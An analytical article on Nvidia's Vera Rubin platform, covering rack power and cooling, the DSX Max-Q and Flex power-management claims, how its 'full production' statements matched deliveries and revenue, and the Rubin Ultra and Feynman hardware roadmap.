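An NVL72 rack can draw nearly as much power as its design can carry. A copper rail called a busbar distributes electricity to the trays, and the liquid-cooled version can carry up to 5,000 amperes. That is 250 kilowatts at the roughly 50 volts such racks normally use, and Gigabyte rates the rack at up to 240 kilowatts. Much more powerful racks will need a higher voltage. At 800 volts, 240 kilowatts requires only 300 amperes. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* describes a power rack, due in the second half of 2026, that takes alternating current from an existing building and delivers 800 volts of direct current to the compute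 racks in its row.

### How much power a POD needs

Nvidia's totals for the POD do not include its power consumption. For the NVL72, the bitcoin-mining data site Hashrate Index gives about 190 kilowatts in an efficient mode (Max-Q) and 230 kilowatts at full power (Max-P). The CPU rack needs up to 123 kilowatts for its processors and memory, as calculated earlier, plus more for its network. The ranges for the other racks in this table are guesses based on what each rack contains.

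| Racks | Number | Power per rack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | 16 | 190–240 kW | 3.0–3.8 MW |
| LPX | 10 | 100–200 kW | 1.0–2.0 MW |
| CPU | 3 | 90–140 kW | 0.3–0.4 MW |
| STX and SPX | 11 | 20–50 kW | 0.2–0.6 MW |
| Whole POD | 40 | | 4.5–6.8 MW |

A POD therefore needs roughly 5 to 7 megawatts before cooling. Most of the uncertainty comes from the LPX racks. Even if all 40 racks used as much power as an NVL72, the total would stay below 10 megawatts.

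### Capacitors for swings of less than a second

Training causes bursts of network traffic, and it also makes the GPUs' power use rise and fall in unison. These swings strain the site's electrical equipment and can disturb the grid.

MGX racks contain capacitors, which store a small amount of electricity and can release it almost instantly. They discharge when the GPUs suddenly need more power and recharge when the GPUs pause, so the draw from the grid changes more slowly. The NVL72 has 400 joules of storage per GPU, six times as much as earlier racks. Its GPUs also monitor the capacitors' charge so they can use the storage more effectively. Nvidia says this lowers peak current by up to 25%. The reduction is valuable because operators have to size cables, breakers and transformers for the peak.

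At 230 kilowatts per rack, each GPU and its share of the other equipment use about 3,200 watts. The 400 joules stored in capacitors for each GPU could replace that whole supply for an eighth of a second, or a quarter of it for half a second. All the GPU capacitors in a POD together store 0.13 kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large laptop battery.

In June, Nvidia's technical post still claimed that the system "eliminates the need for massive battery packs". By August, Nvidia had dropped that claim and said only that the capacitors protect against swings of less than a second. The later version is right, because a site's demand can fall by many megawatts for minutes when a large training job crashes, and capacitors of this size can't offset a drop that long.

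### Cooling with 45°C water

All the racks accept cooling water as warm as 45°C. In Nvidia's example layout, the building supplies 41°C water to units that cool a separate loop, which enters the racks at 45°C.

Warm water saves energy because heat flows by itself only from hot to cold. Water leaves the racks well above 45°C, so in many climates outside air can cool it to 41°C using only fans and large radiators. If the racks needed much colder water, the site would have to run compressors on hot days, as a refrigerator does. The loop is closed, so this method also doesn't evaporate water.

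Nvidia says the savings compared with 35°C water can power up to 10% more NVL72 racks. That is plausible in a hot location, because an operator has to reserve enough electricity to run the compressors on the hottest day of the year, even if they are idle most of the time. Warmer water frees up that reserve. In a cool climate, outside air can usually cool the water to 35°C too, so the gain would be much smaller.

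### Max-Q and the 30% claim

Nvidia sells the power system as part of DSX, a set of reference designs and software for whole data centres. DSX includes a simulator for planning a site, a system for exchanging data between computers and building equipment, and two power-management programs, Max-Q and Flex.

The motive is the cost of unused power. Huang said at GTC that a one-gigawatt site costs about $40 billion over 15 years before it contains any computers. At that rate, each unused megawatt wastes about $300 an hour.

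Operators usually reserve enough power for every rack to run at its peak, although the racks rarely all peak at once. DSX Max-Q reserves less and moves power to wherever the work needs it. The hardware inside a rack can also shift power between CPUs, GPUs and switches.

A site with 10 megawatts for NVL72s can power 43 racks at 230 kilowatts each, or 52 racks at 190 kilowatts, which is 21% more. If all 52 needed full power at once, they would draw 12 megawatts, so the software would have to slow some of them down.

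This falls short of the 30% that Nvidia attributed to Max-Q in its launch announcement. The technical post more carefully describes 30% as an upper limit that includes 45°C cooling. Including cooling explains most of the discrepancy, because 21% more racks from Max-Q and 10% more from cooling compound to 33%. An operator who already cools with warm water can therefore expect closer to 20%.

Output also rises less than the number of GPUs. By a common rule of thumb, a chip's power use near the top of its range rises with the cube of its clock speed. Cutting a rack's power by 17%, from 230 to 190 kilowatts, would then reduce its speed by about 6%. The 52 slower racks would do about 14% more arithmetic than the 43 faster ones. Decode would slow down less, since it depends mainly on memory speed. The extra output helps a site that can't get more electricity, but the operator has to buy 21% more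 racks to get it.

Nvidia's estimates have since grown. The Energy Mag describes a newer package, DSX MaxLPS, that combines warm-water cooling with power tuning inside the rack to fit up to 40% more GPUs. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Pushes DSX Deeper Into Data Center Infrastructure* gives this estimate for a hypothetical 100-megawatt site, and Futurum Group's *NVIDIA DSX Promises More Revenue per Gigawatt. Who Actually Captures It?* attributes it to Nvidia.

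StorageReview reports a smaller gain by a partner, Phaidra, which makes control software for data centres. Phaidra used Max-Q in an AI agent that gets about 10% more computing by avoiding spikes in cooling. Huang said in the keynote that he had no doubt there was "a factor of two" to gain from managing power and cooling better. None of these figures comes close to that, and they overlap too much to add together.

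### Could DSX Flex unlock 100 gigawatts?

DSX Flex connects a data centre to the electricity grid's control systems, so the site can reduce its consumption when the grid is short of power. According to The Energy Mag, DSX Flex responds to signals including requests to cut demand, price changes and emergency load shedding.

At the launch, Nvidia said that Flex was "unlocking 100 gigawatts of stranded grid power". In a fuller announcement, Nvidia and Emerald AI, a start-up whose software adjusts data centres' power use, say that flexible sites can help unlock "up to" 100 gigawatts across the US power system.

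The argument depends on utilities building for peak demand, which lasts only a few hours a year. Suppose a region can supply 100 gigawatts and demand exceeds 95 gigawatts for just 50 hours a year. A new five-gigawatt data centre that always runs at full power would require new plants and lines for those 50 hours. If it can shut down during them, the existing grid can supply it for the rest of the year, and it loses only 0.6% of its running time. A developer who would otherwise wait years for a connection should gladly accept that loss.

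Nvidia's figure of 100 gigawatts for the United States alone is almost twice the average power that data centres used worldwide in 2025. They used about 485 terawatt-hours that year, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), which is an average of 55 gigawatts. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because 100 gigawatts is a capacity and data centres seldom use all of theirs. If they used 70% of it on average, worldwide capacity would be about 79 gigawatts, still well below Nvidia's figure.

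The figure is better read as an upper limit on how much flexible demand the American grid could accept than as the power Flex will deliver. Using all of it would take nearly 17,000 PODs at 6 megawatts each, with about 19 million Rubin GPUs in total. Limits on local power lines would rule out some sites, and utilities would have to trust data centres to cut their consumption when asked. Still, StorageReview reports that projects totalling more than 200 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the US grid, so even a tenth of the promised capacity would be useful.

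The software also may not provide all of the flexibility. Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, said that its system coordinates computing "alongside onsite energy resources", such as batteries or generators. A site with enough of these can reduce its demand on the grid without slowing its GPUs. Parameter reports that energy companies including AES, NextEra and Vistra will supply new generation for such projects. In August, Nvidia signed an agreement with Lancium, which builds large computing campuses with their own power plants and storage. This approach may well work, but part of the extra capacity then comes from new equipment rather than stranded power.

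Trials so far have been small compared with the claim. Emerald AI says it completed a demonstration in Hillsboro, Oregon, with Nvidia, the utility Portland General Electric and the research institute EPRI. It says the site followed the utility's signals precisely while protecting its most important work. Parameter also mentions earlier tests in five commercial data centres. The first commercial-scale use of Flex was planned for 2026 at Nvidia's own 96-megawatt research centre in Virginia, which has about a thousandth of the capacity Nvidia hopes to unlock.

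Flex works best for training and overnight jobs, which can wait a few hours for the grid to recover. It is least suited to serving the fast, expensive tokens that Nvidia sells LPX racks to produce, because customers pay for those tokens to avoid waiting.

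## What "full production" meant, judged by deliveries and sales

When Nvidia presented the 40-rack POD in March 2026, it said that all seven of the platform's chips were in full production. It did not begin shipping production racks until the quarter from 27 July to 25 October. The March claim could still be true, because "full production" has no fixed meaning and turning silicon wafers into a usable rack takes many months. But the phrase was easy to misread. In March, Peddie's *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* described Vera Rubin as "now shipping".

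### From a finished design to a working rack

The times in this table are rough industry norms for large AI chips, not Nvidia's figures.

| Stage | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | Designers send the finished design to the chip factory | |
| First silicon | The factory makes a small batch, and engineers find and fix faults | 6–12 months |
| Volume wafer production | The factory processes wafers in large numbers | 3–4 months per wafer |
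| Packaging | Specialist plants cut up the wafers, test the dies and join them to HBM | 1–2 months |
| Rack assembly | Server makers build and test trays and racks | 1–2 months |
| Installation | The operator connects power, cooling and networks, then tests the racks together | 1–3 months |
| General availability | The operator's customers can rent the system | |

A chip company can reasonably say "full production" once its factory is processing wafers in volume. A server maker would more likely mean that finished racks are leaving its plant at the planned rate. A cloud company says a system is "in production" when it is doing real work for users. These stages can be most of a year apart.

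The timing of the first shipments suggests that Nvidia's March claim of "full production" referred to the chips. For a rack to ship in early September, its GPUs would have had to start as wafers between January and April. The claim was therefore plausible for the chips, at least in the sense that large numbers of wafers were being processed, but it was not true of the racks.

Chip companies send customers engineering samples long before production units, so a rack can be running at a cloud company while volume shipments are still months away. Nvidia records a sale when control of the goods passes to the buyer, often a server maker, so it can report revenue before anyone has switched the rack on.

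### Nvidia's statements in order

| Date | Nvidia's statement | Deliveries around that time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Six chips are "in fab", with volume production due in 2026 | |
| 5 January 2026 | Vera Rubin is in full production | |
| 16 March | All seven chips are in full production | |
| 31 May | The platform is "ramping into full production" | CoreWeave receives its first rack in June |
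| 24 August | LPX is "now in full production" | Nebius and Groq plan to install it |
| 26 August | Vera Rubin is "now in full production" and also "ramping into full production" | Racks run at five cloud companies, and CoreWeave starts operation in September |
| 17 November | The NVL72 "has shipped" | Oracle and Google rent out Vera Rubin systems, and Nscale follows CoreWeave |

The August 2025 statement comes from FactSet's transcript of the earnings call, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). "In fab" presumably meant the first-silicon stage. At CES in January, Nvidia claimed full production but also promised products from its partners in the second half of the year, and it repeated that promise in March. Together, the claim and the promise made clear that "full production" did not mean finished systems.

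Nvidia's May announcement that it was "ramping into" full production looks like a retreat from its January claim to be there already, most likely because it had switched from talking about chips to talking about complete systems. In the same press release, Nvidia (2026) said that production shipments would begin in the autumn. Yet the phrase had lost most of its meaning by then, because Nvidia also described its partners as being in "full-scale production", including companies such as MinIO and Nutanix, which sell software.

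In its August earnings release, Nvidia (2026) quoted Huang as saying that Vera Rubin was "now in full production", but in the list of highlights it described the platform as still "ramping into" full production.

The accounts in that release are better evidence than its wording. Nvidia's inventories grew by $5.8 billion between late April and late July, to $31.6 billion. At Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75% (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products), the Vera Rubin systems it sold in the following quarter would have cost about $5 billion to make. Some of the extra stock was surely for Blackwell systems, but the increase is about the size you would expect if Nvidia was building up parts for Vera Rubin during those months.

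Nvidia delivered systems in the second half of 2026, as it had promised. But buyers could tell little from the phrase "full production" about when they could get a rack.

### Who had racks by November

CoreWeave received its first rack in June, and its July benchmark used an engineering sample. Nvidia said in August that racks were "running" at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, but some or all of those racks may also have been samples or early units.

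Nvidia's November results release, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, lists the same five companies and adds that racks would soon come online at SpaceXSI (earlier SpaceXAI). The real progress since August was that Oracle had made its NVL72 systems generally available and Google had done the same with A5X, its Vera Rubin cloud service. General availability is the hardest of these milestones to exaggerate, because outside customers can check it by trying to rent the hardware.

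The release is vaguer about the AI labs. Nvidia says it expanded Anthropic's access to Blackwell and Vera Rubin through cloud providers, without separating the two. Meta was planning a larger deployment of Vera Rubin. OpenAI appears in the release as a user of Vera CPUs, which doesn't show how many Rubin GPUs it had.

Kerravala (2026) writes in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. "Production" here means running customers' work. The cable-free trays should shorten start-up, and operators had already learned to handle similar liquid-cooled racks with Blackwell. Nobody outside these companies has published a record of how long the installations took or how often the racks failed afterwards.

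### LPX remained a plan for its first customers

There is much less evidence for LPX. When Nvidia announced full production of the racks on 24 August, it named Nebius as the first cloud company to adopt them, but Nebius only "plans" to add LPX to Token Factory, its service for running models. Groq was to adopt the racks after Nebius.

Groq said it was working with Dell to deploy LPX alongside NVL72 racks and would bring the capacity online, but gave no date. Groq is buying the LPX racks from Nvidia, and they use a chip that Groq's former engineers designed. There is no clear sign that either company was serving customers from LPX by early December. The only LPX system with published results was in Nvidia's data centre.

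LPX isn't necessarily late, since even the NVL72 reached customers months after Nvidia first claimed it was in full production. The LPU doesn't use the scarcest parts of a Rubin GPU, so its production could well grow faster. But installation may be slower, because nobody has yet shown LPX and NVL72 racks working together at scale with customers' traffic.

### Shortages of memory and packaging

An analyst asked Nvidia on its August call to rank its supply bottlenecks, including power, land, memory and wafers. According to the summary in StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language transcript of the call, Nvidia declined to single one out and replied that the whole supply chain was under strain and every part had to expand together. The summary adds that Nvidia had secured "70%" of supply and that demand was much higher. Since Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for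 its next fiscal year at the same time, it more likely meant that it had enough supply for that growth than that it lacked 30% of its parts.

Memory seems to be the component in shortest supply. Futurum Research's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia's purchase commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory, and that customers had been told prices for some AI servers would rise by more than 15%. Nvidia also signed a multi-year agreement with the memory maker SK hynix. Nvidia now lists a lower bandwidth for Rubin, probably in part because the HBM4 suppliers had trouble reaching 22 TB/s. If so, Nvidia kept to its schedule partly by accepting slower memory. That was probably the right choice for most buyers, who would lose more from a delay of several months than from a 13% cut in bandwidth, but they did not get quite the product announced in March.

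In November Nvidia announced plans to expand manufacturing with six suppliers involved in chip packaging and testing. Amkor and Siliconware package chips, King Yuan tests them, and Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics make substrates, the small, dense circuit boards that chips sit on. The plans suggest that Nvidia had no spare capacity.

Rack assembly caused much of the trouble with Blackwell. To avoid a repeat with Vera Rubin, Nvidia has simplified the trays and enlisted many suppliers, with more than 350 factories in 30 countries by its count in May. Sales figures are a better test of output than the number of factories, since a single missing part can hold up a rack.

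### About $20 billion of Vera Rubin in one quarter

| | Quarter to 26 July | Quarter to 25 October | Forecast for the next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion | $130 billion, plus or minus 3% |
| Data centre revenue | $89.0 billion | $107.6 billion | |
| Gross margin | 75.0% | 74.8% | 71–72% |
| Weeks in the quarter | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Revenue per week | $7.4 billion | $8.9 billion | $9.3 billion |

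Nvidia reported that revenue in the October quarter was 103% higher than a year earlier. Revenue beat Nvidia's own forecast of $108 billion and the analysts' average forecast of $109.1 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

Vera Rubin brought in about $20 billion in the quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That is 19% of data centre revenue and slightly more than the $18.6 billion increase in that revenue from the previous quarter. Sales of other data centre products, mostly Blackwell systems, therefore stayed about level.

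Nvidia calls the Vera Rubin ramp the fastest in its history. That is clearly true in dollars, but Blackwell's start was faster relative to the size of the company. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in its first quarter of large shipments, which ended in January 2025. Nvidia's data centre business was then only a third of its present size, and Blackwell made up 31% of it.

Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, notes that Nvidia gave neither the number of racks it shipped nor their average price. Assuming Nvidia earns $5–8 million per rack, $20 billion in revenue corresponds to 2,500–4,000 racks with 180,000–288,000 GPUs. At 190–230 kilowatts each, the racks would need 0.5–0.9 gigawatts in total, and they would contain 1.4–2.3 million stacks of HBM4. Even the low end of this range is volume production. Fewer racks must have been running by late October,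 because part of the revenue was for equipment still with server makers or awaiting installation.

Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter implies revenue growth of 12%, but the quarter has an extra week. Per week, revenue would grow by only 4%, down from 20% in the quarter before. Nvidia often beats its forecasts, most recently by 7%, so the slowdown may reflect its caution more than its supply. The forecast also assumes no sales of data centre processors to China.

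The expected fall in gross margin is mainly due to memory prices. Three percentage points of margin on $130 billion of revenue are worth about $4 billion. In August, Nvidia expected the margin to recover to 72–73% in the following year as it raised its own prices, so its customers will pay part of the added memory cost.

Nvidia's purchase commitments kept growing and reached $390 billion, according to Shilov. Kress says the supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Nvidia's growth and margin forecasts imply production costs of about $200 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, so the commitments would cover nearly two years at that rate. They give Nvidia a strong claim on scarce memory but would leave it with very large bills if demand fell.

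Nvidia published these results five days after Huang resigned as chief executive, president and director on 12 November. Kress, the finance chief and now also interim chief executive, said that Vera Rubin was "off to an explosive start" and that the roadmap was on track. Kyber, a rack design planned for later chips, has reportedly been delayed.

### The $1 trillion forecast

At GTC in March, Huang said he expected at least $1 trillion from Blackwell and Vera Rubin through 2027. It is unclear whether he meant revenue or purchase orders. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported the figure as revenue, as did Nvidia's own account of the keynote, which gives the period as 2025 through 2027. Peddie described it as purchase orders. Revenue is the stronger claim, and the one outsiders can check, because it requires a delivery, whereas orders can be delayed or canceled.

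The figure updates Huang's October 2025 forecast of $500 billion through 2026. Nvidia said on its earnings call the following month that this forecast counted Blackwell and Rubin revenue from the start of 2025 (transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*). The new total was twice as large, but it also covered a third year. If the estimate for the first two years had not changed, Huang was in effect adding $500 billion for 2027.

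Nvidia's later forecasts go well beyond that. In August it predicted growth of about 70% for the fiscal year ending in January 2028, and in November it raised the forecast to about 75%. Its fiscal years end in late January, so they match calendar years closely enough for a rough check.

| Fiscal year ending in January | Total revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $216 billion | Reported |
| 2027 | $424 billion | Three reported quarters and Nvidia's forecast for the fourth |
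| 2028 | $741 billion | Growth of 75% |
| All three | $1,381 billion | |

Data centres have supplied at least 90% of revenue over this period, which would make their share about $1.25 trillion. Some of that comes from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and from products that Huang may not have counted, but the total is far enough above $1 trillion to allow for them.

By November 2026, the forecast, which had sounded bold in March, had become a low estimate. It doesn't depend on the 75% growth. By late October, Nvidia had taken in about $466 billion from data centres since the start of the period. To reach $1 trillion by January 2028, it needs another $534 billion in five quarters, or $107 billion a quarter, which is almost exactly its data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. With no growth, it would fall short only by the amount of the older chips' sales.

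The main risk is that customers might not be able to keep paying at this rate. Nvidia is now helping to finance some of the demand for its own products. Futurum Research describes partnerships with six investment firms that aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, and a data centre project in Ohio for which Nvidia's guarantees could reach $105 billion. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which leaves about $150 billion for customers if the $390 billion is all for supplies.

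Nvidia also spent $42 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July. Its balance sheet doesn't show how much of that money came back as orders. Over the same period, the amount customers owed Nvidia rose from $38 billion to $63 billion, or from about 51 to 60 days of sales. Large shipments late in a quarter can cause such a rise, so it is not a sign of distress by itself. If the increase continued after shipments had levelled off, it would be an early warning that buyers were struggling to pay for their racks.

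## The roadmap to Rubin Ultra, Feynman and optical NVLink

At GTC 2026, Huang also presented Nvidia's roadmap after Vera Rubin. Nvidia plans to launch Rubin Ultra, a larger version of the Rubin GPU, in 2027 and Feynman, a new design named after the physicist Richard Feynman, in 2028. This table combines the keynote roadmap with Nvidia's technical post on the POD.

| | Rubin, 2026 | Rubin Ultra, 2027 | Feynman, 2028 |
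|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 2 compute dies, 288 GB of HBM4 | 4 compute dies, 1 TB of HBM4E | Stacked dies, custom HBM |
| CPU | Vera | Vera | Rosa |
| LPU | LP30 | LP35 | LP40 |
| NVLink switch | NVLink 6 | NVLink 7 | NVLink 8 |
| Ethernet switch | Spectrum-6 | Spectrum-6 | Spectrum-7 |
| Network adapter | ConnectX-9 | ConnectX-9 | ConnectX-10 |
| Rack | Oberon | Oberon or Kyber | Kyber |
| GPUs in one NVLink group | 72 | 72, 144 or 576 | Up to 1,152 |

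Oberon is the rack design used in today's NVL72, and Kyber is a denser rack with 144 GPUs. Nvidia said in 2025 that Rubin Ultra would have four dies and 1 TB of memory, but analysts reported in July 2026 that the company had dropped that version of the chip.

### What changed after GTC 2025

Nvidia first listed Feynman at GTC 2025, with the Vera CPU and an unspecified next generation of HBM. By GTC 2026 it had replaced Vera with the Rosa CPU, changed the memory to custom HBM and confirmed that it would stack the GPU's dies. It had also added optical NVLink and the LPUs, which came from the Groq deal.

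In 2025, NVL576 meant a single Kyber rack with 144 GPUs, because Huang counted each GPU's four dies separately. Nvidia now calls that rack the NVL144 and uses NVL576 for a system of eight Oberon racks with 576 GPUs. The new system has four times as many GPUs, so the 2025 specifications for NVL576 don't apply to it.

Nvidia also redesigned the Kyber rack. According to Patel and colleagues, the 2025 prototype had 72 compute blades (thin trays that stand upright), each with two GPUs and two CPUs. The 2026 version has 36 blades, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. The rack still has 144 GPUs but half as many CPUs.

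Nvidia now also offers Rubin Ultra in the Oberon rack, which may be the most useful change for the company. In 2025 it had presented the chip only in the new Kyber rack, so a problem with Kyber would have delayed the chip too.

### Why copper limits the size of a group

A larger NVLink group lets an operator spread a mixture-of-experts model over more GPUs, which raises speed and total output. But all the GPUs in a group have to connect to the same switches, and Nvidia uses copper for these links wherever it can because copper costs less and uses less power than optical links.

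Copper carries fast signals only a short distance because a wire loses a fixed share of the signal's power with every metre, and that share grows with the signal's speed. If a tenth of the power is left after one metre, a hundredth is left after two and a thousandth after three. At NVLink's 200 gigabits per second per lane, a plain copper cable works over a metre or two. Nvidia therefore has to fit more GPUs within that distance or switch to optical links.

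Faster lanes would not help with distance, and they are hard to build. NVLink already sends 200 gigabits per second in each direction at once over the same pair of wires. Patel and colleagues write that Nvidia has been unable to double the lane speed again. They say a Rubin Ultra GPU has 72 lanes, which provide 3.6 TB/s counting both directions, the same bandwidth Nvidia advertised for the ordinary Rubin GPU in March.

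Packing GPUs more tightly also concentrates their power use. In 2025 Nvidia said a Kyber rack would need 600 kilowatts. At about 50 volts, that is 12,000 amperes, more than twice the limit of the busbar in existing racks. The rack would therefore need the planned 800-volt supply.

### Kyber: 144 GPUs in one rack

In an Oberon rack, thousands of cables run behind the trays. Kyber replaces them with two large circuit boards called midplanes. The compute blades plug into one side of a midplane and the switch blades into the other.

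Patel and colleagues describe 12 switch blades with six NVLink 7 chips each, for a total of 72 switches. Each switch has 144 lanes. Since each GPU has 72 lanes, every GPU can have one lane to every switch:

144 GPUs × 72 lanes = 72 switches × 144 lanes = 10,368

Any GPU can therefore reach any other through a single switch. But every switch lane is now in use, so this simple network can't grow beyond 144 GPUs without switches that have more lanes.

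Companies in the supply chain have explored a larger version, the NVL288, which Nvidia did not announce at GTC. It would connect two adjacent Kyber racks with copper. Patel and colleagues estimate that this would take up to 20,736 additional pairs of wires. The NVL288 would also need switches with twice as many lanes, or some GPUs would have to share links. Their evidence from suppliers suggests that NVLink 7 switches have the same bandwidth as NVLink 6 switches, but they find this illogical and believe the real figure is twice as high. These details come from prototypes, and Nvidia is still redesigning the rack for Rubin Ultra.

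### Joining eight racks with light

Nvidia adds a second layer of switches to connect more GPUs than one switch can serve. In the NVL576, copper links connect each GPU to switches in its own rack, and optical links connect those switches to the second layer, which joins all eight racks. Data for another rack goes up to the second layer and back down, so it crosses three switches instead of one.

The second layer is expensive. If Nvidia wants full bandwidth between racks and uses 144-lane switches, each first-layer switch gives 72 lanes to GPUs and 72 to the second layer.

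| | Eight separate NVL72 racks | One NVL576 |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes from GPUs | 41,472 | 41,472 |
| Lower switches | 288 | 576 |
| Upper switches | None | 288 |
| Optical lanes between the layers | None | 41,472 |

The system needs three times as many switches. With ordinary plug-in optics, which carry four lanes each, it would also need 20,736 modules. At $1,000 and 15 watts apiece, as assumed earlier for the CPU rack, they would cost $21 million and use about 310 kilowatts. The cost works out to $2.6 million per rack, or a third to a half of the $5–8 million assumed earlier for a whole Vera Rubin rack. Nvidia could save money by providing less bandwidth between racks than inside them, but that would weaken the reason for building one large group.

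This is why Nvidia wants co-packaged optics for NVLink, with the optical converters inside the switch package. If NVLink gets the fivefold power saving that Nvidia claims for its Ethernet switches, the optics would use about 60 kilowatts instead of 310.

Nvidia has already built Polyphe, a working NVL576 made from GB200 racks, for internal use. Patel and colleagues say it uses plug-in optics, which made an earlier design of this kind too expensive to be worth running. Polyphe is good evidence that the network can work, but not that Nvidia can sell it at a reasonable price. Patel and colleagues expect the Rubin Ultra version to appear only in low volumes, for testing.

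It is also unclear how many customers need such a large group. If each layer of a model has 256 experts, 256 GPUs are enough to give each expert its own. To use all 576, an operator has to copy or split experts, which brings smaller gains. Models with many more experts would benefit more.

### How much of NVL1152 will be optical?

For Feynman, Nvidia plans to join eight Kyber racks into an NVL1152. Its technical post says this system will use optical links "for rack-to-rack scale-up", which suggests copper inside each rack. But the day after the keynote, Huang told financial analysts that NVL1152 would be "all CPO".

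Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to use copper between the GPUs and switches within each rack and co-packaged optics only between racks, which they say is its current plan. Optical links straight from the GPU would avoid the problems of faster copper lanes, but they would be harder to manufacture, cost more and probably fail more often. In a full-bandwidth network with two layers of switches, each GPU lane has a matching lane between the layers. Making the GPU lanes optical too would therefore double the number of optical links, and half of them would end in packages that also contain an expensive GPU.

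Huang may have meant only that NVL1152 would not use plug-in modules. If he meant that it would have no copper NVLink, his statement contradicts what the suppliers have heard. Patel and colleagues' version looks more likely for now because it needs fewer new parts to work at once, but they say that it "could easily change".

### Stacked dies, custom memory and Rosa

Nvidia has confirmed that Feynman will have stacked dies, custom HBM and a new CPU, but it has published no speeds or capacities.

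Rubin's compute dies sit side by side and are already close to the maximum size, so adding silicon means adding dies, which widens the package and lengthens the paths between dies. Stacking puts one die on top of another and connects them through a very large number of short vertical links. These links use less power and can carry far more data than links along the edge of a die.

The main obstacle to stacking dies is heat. Two stacked dies that each use as much power as an unstacked one have to shed twice the heat through the same surface, and the heat from the lower die has to pass through the upper one. So far, companies have mostly stacked memory on processors, as AMD does with extra cache in some of its desktop chips. Cache uses little power, so stacking two layers that both do heavy arithmetic would be harder. Nvidia may limit the problem by putting cache or communication circuits in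 one of the layers.

Patel and colleagues add that Feynman will use A16, TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process, and hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two dies directly without solder. Both details are consistent with what Nvidia has said, but they come from the analysts.

An HBM stack consists of memory dies on top of a base die, which handles communication with the GPU. The memory maker normally supplies a base die that any customer can use, but in custom HBM the customer decides what goes into the base die. Nvidia could, for example, move the memory controllers from the GPU into the base die and use the freed space for arithmetic. However, a custom stack is harder to replace with one from another supplier, which matters when memory is scarce.

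Nvidia is also shortening the time between CPUs. Vera followed Grace after about four years, and Rosa is due two years after Vera. The faster schedule makes sense if agents make CPUs a bottleneck, as Nvidia argues. It also gives AMD and Intel less time to overtake Vera before its successor arrives.

### LP35 and LP40

The LP35, a minor revision of the Groq 3 LPU, adds NVFP4, which halves the number of LPX racks a large model needs. A two-trillion-parameter model would need about eight, fewer than the ten in Nvidia's reference POD. Patel and colleagues expect few other changes because Nvidia wants to release the chip quickly, and they say it will stay on Samsung's 4-nanometre process.

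The LP40, planned for the Feynman generation, is a much bigger change.

| | LP30 | LP40 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Samsung, SF4 | TSMC, N3P |
| Links between chips | Groq's own | NVLink |
| Memory | SRAM on the chip | SRAM, with DRAM stacked on the chip |
| Packaging | Single die, no advanced packaging | TSMC's CoWoS-R, an advanced type |

Nvidia's roadmap includes NVLink for the LP40. The other entries in the LP40 column come from Patel and colleagues. NVLink could let GPUs and LPUs exchange data directly, without the Ethernet network and FPGAs that now connect them. Faster transfers between the chips may improve speed more than faster arithmetic would.

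The stacked DRAM would address the LPU's other weakness, its tiny memory. Patel and colleagues say it would be only slightly slower than SRAM and that SK hynix will supply it. With enough of it, LPUs could hold more of users' KV caches and depend less on GPUs for attention.

But moving to TSMC and advanced packaging would lose the current chip's supply advantage. Feynman's expected switch to A16 could free some 3-nanometre capacity by 2028, though many other companies will want it.

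Meanwhile, Nvidia has started working with Cerebras, the LPX rack's main competitor. Nvidia announced their multi-year partnership on 1 December, according to *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破* (杨, 2026). Nvidia's GB300 racks will handle prefill, Cerebras' CS-3 systems will handle decode, and Nvidia's Dynamo software will coordinate them. The companies plan to extend this to the Vera Rubin NVL72 and the newer CS-4 and CS-5 in 2027, and they are exploring a connection through NVLink.

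Nvidia has not abandoned the LPU. At the same event it said that CrowdStrike, Cisco and other security companies were using LPX to speed up their models. But Nvidia would have little reason to help sell Cerebras systems if it expected LPX to meet all the demand for fast decode. It may prefer to sell GPUs for prefill to customers who would otherwise pair Cerebras systems with another company's chips, as Amazon has done.

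### The reported delay of Kyber

On 6 July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported in a series of posts on X that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028. 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, gives a detailed account of the posts, which contained four main claims:

- Manufacturers were still struggling to make the midplane.
- Nvidia had cancelled a stopgap called NVL72x2, which placed two Oberon racks back to back and joined them with copper.
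- The NVL576 would probably be late or remain a low-volume product because of problems with co-packaged optics.
- Nvidia had cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra and kept a two-die version with about half the performance.

The first claim is easy to believe. 龙 cites a technical analysis that describes the midplane as a 78-layer board, made by pressing together three 26-layer boards, with copper lines no more than 25 micrometres wide. If each layer had a 99% chance of being free of serious faults, only 46% of finished boards would be free of them. Testing the three smaller boards before joining them would reduce waste, but joining them can also cause faults.

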